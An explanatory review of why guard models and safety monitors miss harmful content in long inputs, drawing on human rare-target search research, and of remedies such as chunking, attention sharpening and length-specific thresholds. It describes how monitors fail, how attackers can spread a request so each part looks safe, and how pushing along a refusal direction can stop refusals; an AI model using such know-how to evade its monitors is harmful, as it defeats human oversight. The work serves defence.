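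The jump from 48% to 70% shows that the surrounding text causes misses. It doesn't show whether the cause is dilution or length, because hiding the filler removes both. Chen and colleagues argue that shortening the input can't be the reason, since the filler-only inputs were just as short and did worse. But those inputs contained no visible harm, so their low alarm rate is unsurprising. The repeated-passage control is better evidence for dilution, because it keeps the input long.

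The 24% is also surprisingly high for inputs with no visible harm, since the same six models wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless inputs on average at 32,768 words. Hiding text may disrupt the models, or the visible filler may have carried some information about the hidden passage.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed attention directly. They identified the 5% of heads that most consistently gave more attention per token to harmful text than to filler. Multiplying those heads' attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8 raised the hit rate by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

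The steady rise is good evidence that these heads affect the verdict. The random heads are a weak comparison, though, because many of them probably gave the passage so little attention that multiplying it by 8 changed almost nothing. The experiment also left out harmless passages, so increasing the attention may only have made the models more likely to flag any passage.

Even the largest gain, 6.4 points, is less than a third of the 22 points the models gained from seeing the passage alone. The rest may depend on other heads, indirect routes to the verdict or what the filler contributes. The experiments therefore show that surrounding text causes misses and that attention in a few heads plays a part, but not that lost attention causes most of the misses. Chen and colleagues say their correlations fall short of "strict causality".

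### Safety training on short text

Dilution depends on the score gap, which a model learns in training. A model trained only on short examples can do well with a small gap, so training doesn't push it to learn the larger gap that long text requires.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a larger model's internal states, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long inputs combined short requests with large amounts of code, and the harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Every probe in the table read the same internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

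| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention, trained on short text | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention, with long text in training | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window counts | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |

Including long text in training nearly eliminated the attention probe's misses on long attacks, so dilution isn't inevitable even at this length. Some of the short-trained probe's misses may have come from a threshold that was too high, since its false-alarm rate of zero left room to lower it. But the last probe also did well on long text after training only on short text, because filler elsewhere in the input can't dilute its highest-scoring window.

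The evidence for full language models comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs*, which is separate from the *LongSafety* benchmark by Lu and colleagues. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on general long text plus safety examples that either included long documents or had them removed. The models became safer in long contexts when the safety examples included the documents. Some of the documents were themselves harmful, so removing them changed the subject matter as well as the length.

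Both results suggest that safety learned on short text carries over poorly to long text, even when a model has had general long-text training.

### Positions the model has not learned

Models also have to track the order of tokens. Many do this by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on the token's position, a method called rotary position encoding. Some of these angles change so slowly that they move outside the training range only when the text is longer than any used in training.

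The resulting failure can be abrupt. One of Hu and colleagues' models, trained on 8,000-token inputs, retrieved a single fact every time at that length and never at 16,000. Rescaling the angles without retraining raised its success rate to 99% at 16,000 tokens and 92% at 32,000, but only 44% at 128,000. The method also sharpens attention, so the change in angles may not explain all of the improvement.

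Guard models began to fail at much shorter lengths than this explanation predicts. WildGuard is built on Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has a stated limit of 32,000 tokens, so *LongGuard*'s longest inputs didn't fit. But WildGuard's hit rate had already fallen from 86% to 14% by 4,096 words. The underlying model could handle that length, even if the later safety training rarely included inputs that long.

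Unfamiliar positions also complicate the question of whether length alone does harm. Du and colleagues hid all the filler from the model but left the remaining tokens at their original positions, and accuracy still fell. Liu reproduced that loss, then applied the method to retrieval. At 32,000 tokens, hiding neutral filler lowered one model's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Hiding the text leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which the model would never have been trained on.

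This objection doesn't apply to all of Du and colleagues' results, because they found a similar decline when the evidence came immediately before the question. However, their results with blank spaces varied widely between models. On a multiple-choice test, adding 30,000 spaces lowered GPT-4o's score by 1 point and Claude 3.5's by 68. Any general effect of length on reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how a particular safety check will behave.

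### Harm in the middle of the input

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that language models used information in the middle of a long input less well than information near either end. This "lost in the middle" effect has since become much smaller in ordinary question answering. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and moved the one containing the answer. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 points between positions for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but by only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, a difference that could be chance with 500 questions.

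Twenty documents are a short input for a current model, so this result doesn't show what happens in much longer ones. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that models' weakness with information in the middle was greatest when the input filled no more than half the context window. When the input filled more of the window, information near the beginning lost its advantage, and models did best with information near the end.

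Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the structure of the model and argues that it exists before training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to training tasks that require models to recall both early and recent information. Both could be right if models start with the weakness and training can strengthen or reduce it.

Several guard models still have a severe form of the problem. In inputs of 8,192 and 16,384 words, NemotronReasoning-4B's hit rate was 44 points lower for passages in the middle than for those at the ends. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard were much less affected. But position can't fully explain the misses, because the average hit rate fell to 31% at 32,768 words even when the harmful prompt came at the very end of the input. The bookkeeper's backdating request also comes at the end, so a weakness in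 the middle wouldn't explain why the agent missed it, though it might explain why a monitor missed the same request after the agent had worked for several more hours.

### Detecting harm without refusing

A chatbot or agent can detect harm and still comply. To study this, researchers often compare a model's average internal state on harmful requests with its average on benign ones. The difference defines a "refusal direction", and a new input's position along it is its refusal score. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) explains that pushing a model's internal state along this direction can make the model refuse, and pushing it the opposite way can stop the model from refusing.

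*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that the refusal signal weakened on harmful requests as a model's written reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, but barely changed on harmless ones. A higher threshold for refusing would not produce that pattern, because it would leave the signal unchanged. But the added text was the model's own reasoning, so benign padding may have a different effect. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano refused more often when they added padding, so the refusal signal can't fade as a general rule.

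In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusal from the internal states of models that reason in writing before they answer. In models that often complied with harmful requests, the classifier's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Switching off about 3% of the attention heads reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and made refusals more common.

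These results suggest that some models detect harm but lose the signal before they answer. However, Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on the final tokens of each text, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning may not mean the same thing as one at the end. Still, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found that signals of harmfulness and refusal are partly separate, and that harmfulness remained easier to read across a conversation. Outside safety, *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) found that models' internal states could reveal where the relevant information was even when the models failed to use it.

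### Comparing models with human searchers

Internal measurements can sort a model's misses much as eye tracking sorts a person's.

| Human searcher | Closest equivalent in a model | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the target | The verdict position gives the passage very little attention | Increase that attention and see whether the alarm returns |
| Looks but doesn't recognise it | The passage's internal states no longer indicate harm | Train a probe on those states and compare short and long text |
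| Demands too much evidence | Harmful and harmless items remain separable, but too few harmful ones cross the threshold | Compare the margins of both kinds of item |

The guard models are closest to the first row, although none of them ignored the passage completely. The softmax gives every token some weight, and the model processes every token in the passage, however little the verdict position attends to it. This differs from a person who never looks in the corner of a suitcase and so has no information about what is there. Kramár and colleagues' probes, by contrast, detected clear signs of harm inside Gemini that a plain average had missed.

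Their results are also evidence against the explanation in the second row, at least for cyberattack requests in that model, because its internal states still indicated harm in very long inputs. The explanation in the third row remains possible for models such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, whose results at different lengths lay almost on one ROC curve.

The reasoning models that Yin and colleagues studied don't clearly fit any row. Their closest human counterpart may be the searcher who presses "absent" out of habit and can correct the answer a moment later. A useful test would be to ask a model to reconsider and see whether it can also correct its answer, because asking a second question takes much less work than retraining.

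## What reduced misses among human inspectors

An inspector who misses a rare target may have demanded too much evidence, stopped searching too early, pressed the wrong key or stopped paying attention. Psychologists have tried more than a dozen remedies, and many had no effect. Several that increased hits also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had become more willing to report a target without getting better at telling targets from other items.

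### Remedies that leave targets rare

In their 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare objects in X-ray pictures of luggage. Slowing people down didn't help. Adding a second, common target helped only if it resembled the rare one. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) report that people found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool appeared often. Putting a water bottle in 44% of the pictures did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

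*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists later attempts that failed. Using an eye tracker to show searchers which areas they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Showing half the objects first and the rest afterwards had no effect either. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall but did not change the gap between rare and common targets.

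In 2022, Taylor and colleagues removed the prevalence effect by asking people to pick the object that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. If the picture contained a target, people often picked it, but they also picked something in every harmless picture. Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people said whether the object they had picked was a target, and the prevalence effect came back. At least part of the effect therefore seems to arise in the final yes-or-no decision, after the searcher has found the best candidate.

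Fleck and Mitroff's correction key removed most misses of rare tools, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites two studies that failed to replicate the result, and notes that Mitroff later co-wrote a paper reporting a prevalence effect. Chen and Howe suggest that the findings differ because a chance to correct answers fixes slips in easy searches but not misses in difficult ones. The key is still easy to provide, and it doesn't encourage false alarms.

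### Bursts of frequent targets

One of the 2007 experiments clearly reduced misses. People searched 1,000 pictures for guns and knives, with a weapon in 2% of them and no feedback. Ten times during the search, they got a burst of 40 extra pictures, half of which contained a weapon, with feedback after each one. They then missed rare weapons no more often than common ones. False alarms also rose and d' stayed about the same, so the bursts had lowered people's criterion for reporting a weapon. The bursts also added 40% to the number of pictures people had to search.

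The feedback probably helped because targets were common in the bursts. With rare targets, feedback tends to make people more cautious.

Researchers later tested bursts on professionals. In 2013, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of X-ray pictures. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Evans and colleagues tested specialists who screen for cervical cancer. Chen and Howe report that in both studies the burst lowered the criterion and raised d'.

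Unequal variances are unlikely to explain the higher d' at the airport. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) cites studies in which the slope of the z-transformed ROC curve for X-ray images was about 0.6, which means the evidence varies more for bags with a threat than for harmless ones. With that slope, lowering the threshold reduces d'. Practice is a more plausible explanation, since the screeners had already worked through three or four sets by the time they improved.

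The benefit also lasts only a few dozen trials by Chen and Howe's estimate, so a checkpoint would have to repeat the bursts many times in a shift.

### Spreading the extra targets through the work

Becker and colleagues compared a burst with single "probe" trials, in which a known target appears among the ordinary work and the inspector then gets feedback. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Half the students also got a burst of 50 extra displays, and the other half got 50 probes scattered through the session. Hits rose by a similar amount in both groups, while false alarms stayed below about 2%. The students took about 8% longer to answer "absent".

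The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. The more often the probes contained one of these letters, the better people became at finding it. When every probe contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one.

Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain why. The 32 participants searched displays of 24 letters, and four out of five probes contained the same target.

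| | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Targets missed because the person never looked at them | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Letters looked at before correctly answering "absent" | 16.5 | 16.8 |

People looked at about as many letters as before, but they chose them differently. If most probes contained an O, they looked first at the Qs, which resemble Os. About two thirds of the extra hits were targets they would otherwise never have looked at.

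Becker and colleagues suggest that probes raise sensitivity, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d' (sensitivity) or c (criterion). A slightly lower criterion could also have added hits without a visible increase in false alarms. But a lower criterion alone would not make people look towards a particular shape, so at least part of the gain probably came from better search.

A fourth experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Half of the 81 participants got none, so they could not tell probes from ordinary displays. Across both groups, hits rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the gain did not differ reliably between them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making targets appear more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because, without it, a probe the searcher misses can't change how common targets seem.

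### Threat image projection

Airports already use something like probes. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When screeners report the threat, they immediately learn that it was fictional. According to Buser, the software usually does this in 1% to 4% of images. It can measure how well screeners perform, train them and make threats seem more common, and the evidence differs for each use.

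Real threats are far too rare to measure each screener's hit rate, but inserted threat images can be frequent enough. An earlier analysis of up to seven months of data found reliability below 0.58, on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable scores. Buser analysed a large set of records from a European airport and found that a reliability of 0.7 requires about 100 inserted threats per screener, or 5,000 bags at an insertion rate of 2%. Buser also compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people try to carry real threats through the checkpoint, and concluded that the inserted images can be a valid measure.

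The scores can still mislead. Buser cites a study in which a third of the inserted images looked unrealistic, so a screener might spot the editing instead of the weapon. A screener who stops every other bag will also score well, so an airport should check how many ordinary bags each screener rejects.

**Training.** American screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites several studies in which continuous assessment and training appeared to improve professionals' detection of rare targets. These studies are evidence for assessment and training in general, but they don't isolate the effect of the inserted images.

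**Apparent prevalence.** Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't easily check because the performance data are classified. Screeners also said the system made the work more engaging.

Engagement may be a better explanation than higher prevalence. Threats remain rare even with the inserted images, and people in laboratory searches miss many targets when only 2% of displays contain one. In contrast, the probes in the first letter experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. An airport's image library also covers many kinds of weapon, so each kind appears even less often, and the letter experiments suggest that seeing one kind may do little to help screeners detect the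 others.

### Extra targets or a second reader

At Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's effort would be better used on "catch trials", extra cases that always contain a target. They had one person instead of two search each ordinary picture and replaced the second searches with catch trials with feedback. This raised the apparent prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. The participants knew the purpose of the extra cases, as radiologists would have to.

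The target was a faint letter T in one experiment and a blurred disc resembling a tumour in the other. In both, the catch-trial arrangement produced more hits and more false alarms than double screening, without convincing evidence of a higher d'. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

One searcher with catch trials separated targets from other items about as well as two searchers without them (double screening), though only seven pairs took part in each experiment. Neither experiment included a single searcher without catch trials, so we can't tell how much either arrangement improves on that. Catch trials also took more time than planned. In the letter experiment, people using them took 22.8 seconds to decide that a picture had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening.

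### Rewards, false feedback and appeals

Hadjipanayi and colleagues tried giving more points for finding rare targets. People searched for three targets, which made up 70%, 20% and 10% of target appearances. One group earned 1 point for finding the most common target, 2 for the next and 7 for the rarest, while another group earned 2 points for any target. The miss rates below are percentages for a typical participant, converted from the study's fitted models.

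| | Commonest target missed | Rarest target missed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 8% | 24% |
| Higher rewards for rarer targets | 10% | 20% |

The higher reward seems to have shifted effort from the common target to the rare one. The rarest target appeared a seventh as often as the most common one and was worth seven times as many points, so someone maximising expected points would have given the two equal priority. People still missed the rarest target about twice as often. The comparison between groups was exploratory, and earlier studies have had mixed results on whether rewards help at all.

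False feedback works more directly on the criterion. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* proposes that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. If 4% of pictures contain a target, harmless pictures outnumber those with targets by 24 to 1, so someone who misses 24% of targets and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless pictures makes equal numbers of both errors and may feel no need to change. When the experimenters falsely told people that they had missed targets, hits and false alarms both rose.

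*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* tested false feedback on people without medical training who searched mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. One group heard that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. They then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, with no significant change in d'. Telling people they were doing well made no difference. Another group heard that they were making too many errors of both kinds, and they raised more false alarms but did not clearly miss fewer cancers.

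Appeals to motivation gave mixed results in the same study. Signing a pledge to search carefully improved d' in a letter search but had no effect with mammograms. Reading an emotive text about saving lives reduced missed cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, so these differences need to be replicated. Participants who were told they were missing too many cancers missed the fewest but rated their motivation lowest, so self-reported motivation is a poor guide to whether such a measure works.

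### Breaks and selection

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a 10-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. In a laboratory, Buser had two groups of screeners inspect images for an hour, one with a 10-minute break every 20 minutes and one without breaks. The breaks had no effect on detection. Buser suggested that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, based on this result and field evidence that hits fall over time only under a heavy workload. Breaks may still make the job less stressful, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent misses that occur because targets are rare.

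An employer could also choose people who miss less. In *Individual differences*, scores at 50% prevalence correlated at 0.67 with scores at 10%. The 50% scores, together with visual memory, vigilance, attentional control and introversion, accounted for more than half of the variation in how well people found rare targets. A short test with common targets could therefore identify good searchers, though the study included no professional searchers.

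### Why more judges can miss more

A second reader helps only by catching targets that the first reader misses. If two readers each miss 30% of targets, the pair misses 9% when their misses are independent and 30% when they miss the same targets. In the 2007 experiments, pairs missed about as many targets as their better member, which is close to the second case. However, a 2021 experiment by Kunar and colleagues found fewer misses with double reading.

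*Errors in visual search* may help explain the disagreement. Misses of clearly visible targets were almost random, so a second look should catch many of them, but people were more likely to miss the same faint target repeatedly. A second reader can also add false alarms. If either reader's alarm counts and each wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, the pair flags up to 19%, which is why screening services use a third reader to settle disagreements. Menneer and colleagues reduced misses by giving each searcher a different type of target to look for.

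Majority voting among a larger group can increase misses. The table shows the share of targets that a majority misses if the judges are equally good and their errors are independent.

| Each judge misses | Majority of 3 misses | Majority of 7 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

Voting cancels errors that differ from one judge to the next, but not a bias they all share. When targets are rare, all the judges lean towards answering "absent". Once the typical judge is more likely to miss a target than to find it, adding votes makes the group more likely to miss it.

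*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51% of them, and majority votes missed more as the group grew from one to seven students. When 25% were blasts, majority votes missed fewer as the group grew.

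The judges' votes may still contain the information needed to find the targets. Suppose each of seven judges independently misses 60% of targets and wrongly flags 3% of harmless items. Requiring four votes for an alarm catches only 29% of targets. Requiring two catches 84%, with false alarms on 1.7% of harmless items. Most of the misses in this example therefore come from the high cut-off. Lowering it would help less if the judges tended to miss the same targets.

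### People who label rare events for AI training

Many AI systems learn to detect rare events from examples that people have labelled, so they can repeat the labellers' misses. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants again looked for blast cells.

Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The remaining third had known answers, which were used to give users feedback and determine the prizes. Epping and colleagues set the share of blasts among these feedback images to either 20% or 50%. They also had some users answer yes or no and others give a probability.

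Raising the share of blasts to 50% in the images with feedback reduced misses on the images without feedback and increased false alarms, as a lower criterion would. Misses fell even though the share of blasts in the images without feedback had not changed. Across all the images a user saw, the share rose only from 20% to 30%.

Asking for probabilities made little difference to individual misses, but it helped when the researchers pooled the answers of nine people. An answer of 45% shows that the person was almost undecided, which a plain "no" does not. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the pooled probabilities missed far fewer blasts than the pooled yes-or-no answers.

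The researchers then corrected the probabilities with a formula that they fitted to the images with known answers:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. A higher β raises every probability, and a higher α moves them further from 50%. The table gives approximate results when blasts make up 20% of the feedback and any probability above 50% counts as an alarm.

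| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then averaged | 55% | Under 3% |
| The same average, corrected again | 9% | 3% |

Correcting each person separately made the misses worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that this correction was unstable because each person had few feedback images. Averaging the answers is another likely reason. Someone who finds an image slightly suspicious, and knows that only a fifth of images show blasts, should give a probability below 50%. The average of nine such answers is also below 50%, even though nine people suspecting the same image is much stronger evidence than one person suspecting it. About three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed blasts.

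The final correction keeps the images in the same order and moves more of them above 50%, so it acts like a lower threshold. Pooling nine people's judgments is what separated the two kinds of cell. Epping and colleagues tested the final correction only on answers they had already corrected individually, so it's unclear whether the individual correction is needed.

Image-recognition networks trained on the labels showed much the same pattern. Those trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels themselves. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the networks trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest. A prevalence of 20% is far higher than in cancer screening, so the size of these gains may not carry over to much rarer events.

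### The measures compared

None of these trials measured lapses of attention directly, so the entries on lapses are the least certain.

| Measure | Likely effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of frequent targets with feedback | Lowers the criterion, sometimes raises sensitivity | Fairly strong, including tests on professionals, but the effect is brief |
| Probes spread through the work | Directs search towards similar targets, which raises sensitivity to them; may lower the criterion | Moderate, from four experiments with simple letters |
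| Threat image projection at current rates | May reduce lapses; effect on the criterion unknown | Moderate for measuring screeners, weak for improving detection |
| Catch trials instead of a second reader | Lowers the criterion | Weak to moderate, from two small experiments |
| More targets among feedback items | Lowers the criterion | Moderate, from one field experiment |
| Higher rewards for rarer targets | Shifts priority between targets; effect on the criterion and sensitivity unclear | Weak and mixed |
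| False feedback about misses | Lowers the criterion | Moderate in the laboratory |
| Pledges and appeals | Sometimes raises sensitivity, sometimes lowers the criterion | Weak and inconsistent |
| A chance to correct answers | Removes slips, with little effect on the criterion or sensitivity | Moderate for easy searches, poor for hard ones |
| Breaks and rotation | Meant to reduce lapses; no gain in detection within an hour | Moderate at ordinary workloads |
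| Independent double reading | Raises the pair's sensitivity if their errors differ | Mixed |
| Pooled probabilities with a final correction | Pooling raises sensitivity, the correction lowers the criterion | Moderate, from one field experiment |
| Selecting good searchers | Raises the average sensitivity of the staff | Moderate, from correlations among students |

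## Choosing a remedy for a model and testing it

Several of the measures that helped human inspectors made them more willing to report a target. A model's operator can often get the same effect by changing a threshold. But the remedy has to fit the cause, and changing a threshold does not make a diluted passage any less diluted.

| What the tests show | First remedy to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
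| Hits fall as the harmful share falls, with false alarms about level | Split the text, or sharpen attention in an open model | More false alarms |
| Hits and false alarms fall together along one ROC curve | A separate threshold for each length | False alarms rise again |
| Verdicts shift with the verdicts before them | A fresh context for each item | Higher running cost |
| The model misses harm even when it fills a long input | Training on long examples, or a more capable model | Cost, and gains that may not extend to other kinds of harm |
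| Misses rise when the instructions call harm rare | Delete the statement | False alarms may rise |

### Splitting the text or sharpening attention

In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tried two remedies for dilution that need no further training. The first, chunked detection, cuts the input into consecutive chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each, and flags the whole input if the model flags any chunk. A passage that is a tiny part of the whole input then makes up a large share of its chunk.

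The second remedy, attention-head sharpening, divides the attention scores of selected heads by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every gap between scores. In the earlier example of a single head, the gap grows from 3 to 6, which raises a 50-token passage's share of attention from 3% to 39% among 32,000 harmless tokens. The researchers sharpened only the 1% to 10% of heads that most consistently gave harmful text more attention than filler. Sharpening requires access to the model's internals, while chunking works on any guard model.

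Both methods first run the guard model as usual and keep any alarm it raises. If it raises none, they use a table fitted in advance to choose the chunk size or the sharpening settings for the input's length.

Chen and colleagues report average improvements of 22% and 13%. These are percentage points, and the relative gains are 35% and 20%. The scores below are averages across six guard models and five tests. Two tests contain only harmful items, so they are scored by hit rate. The other three are scored by F1, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

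| | No remedy | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 61.8 | 83.6 | 74.3 |
| False alarms in the main test | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Text processed, 256-word inputs | 1× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Text processed, 32,768-word inputs | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

The gains from chunking varied widely between models, with 40 points for NemotronGuardV3 and none for PolyGuard. Some of the improvement had little to do with dilution. YuFeng-XGuard's hit rate on one test rose from 11% to 100%, mainly because its answers to the whole prompts had been unreadable.

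A lower threshold would also have raised the hit rate, but it can't explain a drop in false alarms. On one test of long responses, sharpening raised F1 from 54 to 69 while false alarms fell from 25% to 16%. Part of that drop may again come from answers becoming readable.

F1 also understates how much false alarms matter. In the main test, 58% of the inputs are harmful, so extra false alarms barely lower precision. Where harmful inputs are rare, a rise in false alarms from 17% to 29% could make the check unusable. An operator should choose the chunk size based on how common harmful inputs are in the actual service and how serious each kind of error is there.

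The table of settings is probably not worth building at first, because a single chunk size for all inputs scored 82.2, only 1.4 points lower than the table. Short inputs are best left whole, because chunking slightly lowered the score at 256 words.

### How chunking multiplies false alarms

Every chunk gives the guard model another chance to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the share of harmless documents it flags is

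1 − (1 − f)^N

for documents of N chunks. A 2% false-alarm rate over 16 chunks gives 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%. Over 64 chunks it gives 73%.

To keep the false-alarm rate for whole documents at 2%, the operator of the 16-chunk check has to cut the rate per chunk to about 0.13%. That requires a higher threshold, so the check misses more harmful chunks. For a guard model with a d' of 3 and bell curves of equal width, the hit rate on a harmful chunk would fall from 83% to 49%. Under the 2% limit, chunking is worthwhile only if dilution was lowering the hit rate by more than this.

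In *LongGuard*, false alarms rose more slowly than the formula suggests. With 256-word chunks, the guard models wrongly flagged 14% of harmless inputs at 256 words (one chunk) and 45% at 32,768 words (128 chunks). If each chunk had a 14% chance of a false alarm, the models would have flagged nearly every input of the longer length. But most of the chunks contained only Wikipedia text that several guard models had already cleared, and a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% on those chunks is enough to produce the 45%. Nobody has screened ordinary documents in this way, so their false-alarm rate could be much higher.

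Chunking failed in a test in ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025), which ran Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector of attacks on language models, over overlapping chunks of agents' records and took each record's highest score. The detector flagged 75% of the records that contained an attack and 71% of those that did not, a d' of about 0.1. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and conversations was only 17%. The agents' records also contained unfamiliar material such as tool calls, so the number of chunks probably explains only part of the higher false-alarm rate.

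How a check combines its scores also matters. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini's internal states, some of which rely on the highest-scoring single tokens. One of these caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The probe that uses the highest-scoring 10-token window wrongly flagged only 1.2% of those inputs.

### Harm that no single chunk contains

With 256-word chunks that don't overlap, a boundary cuts through a 100-word passage about 39% of the time. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that avoids this by reading long inputs through overlapping windows. Any passage shorter than the overlap then falls entirely within at least one window. If each window overlaps the next by half, the model reads about twice as much text.

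Overlap doesn't help when the parts of a request are far apart. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent which invoices the auditor hasn't seen, and two hours later asks it to change the dates on "those three". Neither message looks harmful by itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that attackers can exploit this by spreading out a request so that each region of the text appears safe.

In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested windows on two tasks, only one of which suits them. The guard compares a model's internal state on a new input with its states on 100 labelled examples. For inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, Ronchetti took readings every 256 tokens instead of only at the end. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for detecting harmful content, but fell from 0.61 to 0.56 for checking whether an answer agreed with a source document. In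 the second task, the answer came at the end of the input, so the earlier readings could not reflect it. The fall could be due to chance, but there was clearly no gain on that task.

A service can use two checks together. For the bookkeeper's agent, a guard model could read each new message with the few before it, so that a long benign history doesn't dilute a blatant request. Splitting the text at message boundaries also avoids cutting a request in half. A monitor could read the whole record at intervals to look for harm that only appears across messages.

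### A threshold for each length

If long text has only raised a model's threshold, the operator can lower it for long inputs. This requires a graded score, such as the probability of the "unsafe" label. The operator collects harmless inputs of each length from real traffic, scores them, and sets the threshold for that length so that only an acceptable share exceeds it. With 1,000 harmless inputs at each length, a false-alarm rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

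The *LongGuard* results for the two Qwen3Guard models allow a rough estimate of how much the hit rate on long text could recover if the operator restored the false-alarm rate from short text. Each model's strict and loose settings define a line on the z-transformed ROC plot for long text. Extending that line to the short-text false-alarm rate gives the estimated hit rate.

| | Hits in short text | Hits in long text | Estimated hits in long text with a new threshold | False alarms with the new threshold |
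|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 85% | 18% | 82% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 88% | 33% | 66% | 15% |

These estimates extrapolate well beyond the measured points, so an operator would need to check them. If they are roughly right, a new threshold would repair Qwen3Guard-Stream almost completely, although the model would then flag more than one in five harmless inputs. Even with one, Qwen3Guard-Gen would still miss a third of harmful inputs, so it would also need a remedy for dilution.

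A guard that works by comparison also needs examples that match the input's length. When Ronchetti compared long inputs with long labelled examples instead of short ones, the area under the curve for harmful content rose from 0.55 to 0.72. Changing the threshold alone could not have produced this gain. Mixing short and long examples worked less well and made the guard slightly worse on short inputs.

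### Training on long examples

Training one of Kramár and colleagues' probes on long examples nearly eliminated its misses, but training then took 22 times the resources. The probe with 10-token windows did nearly as well without long examples, so changing a probe's design may be more efficient.

Training the probe on long text fixed its weakness on long inputs but left most of its other weaknesses. It still missed 29% of attacks that built up over several turns and 36% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

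*AprielGuard* is a guard model that ServiceNow trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It caught 91% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, on the agents' records where the chunked detector failed. But ServiceNow built this test and had included agents' records in the training data, so the model may do worse on records from other sources.

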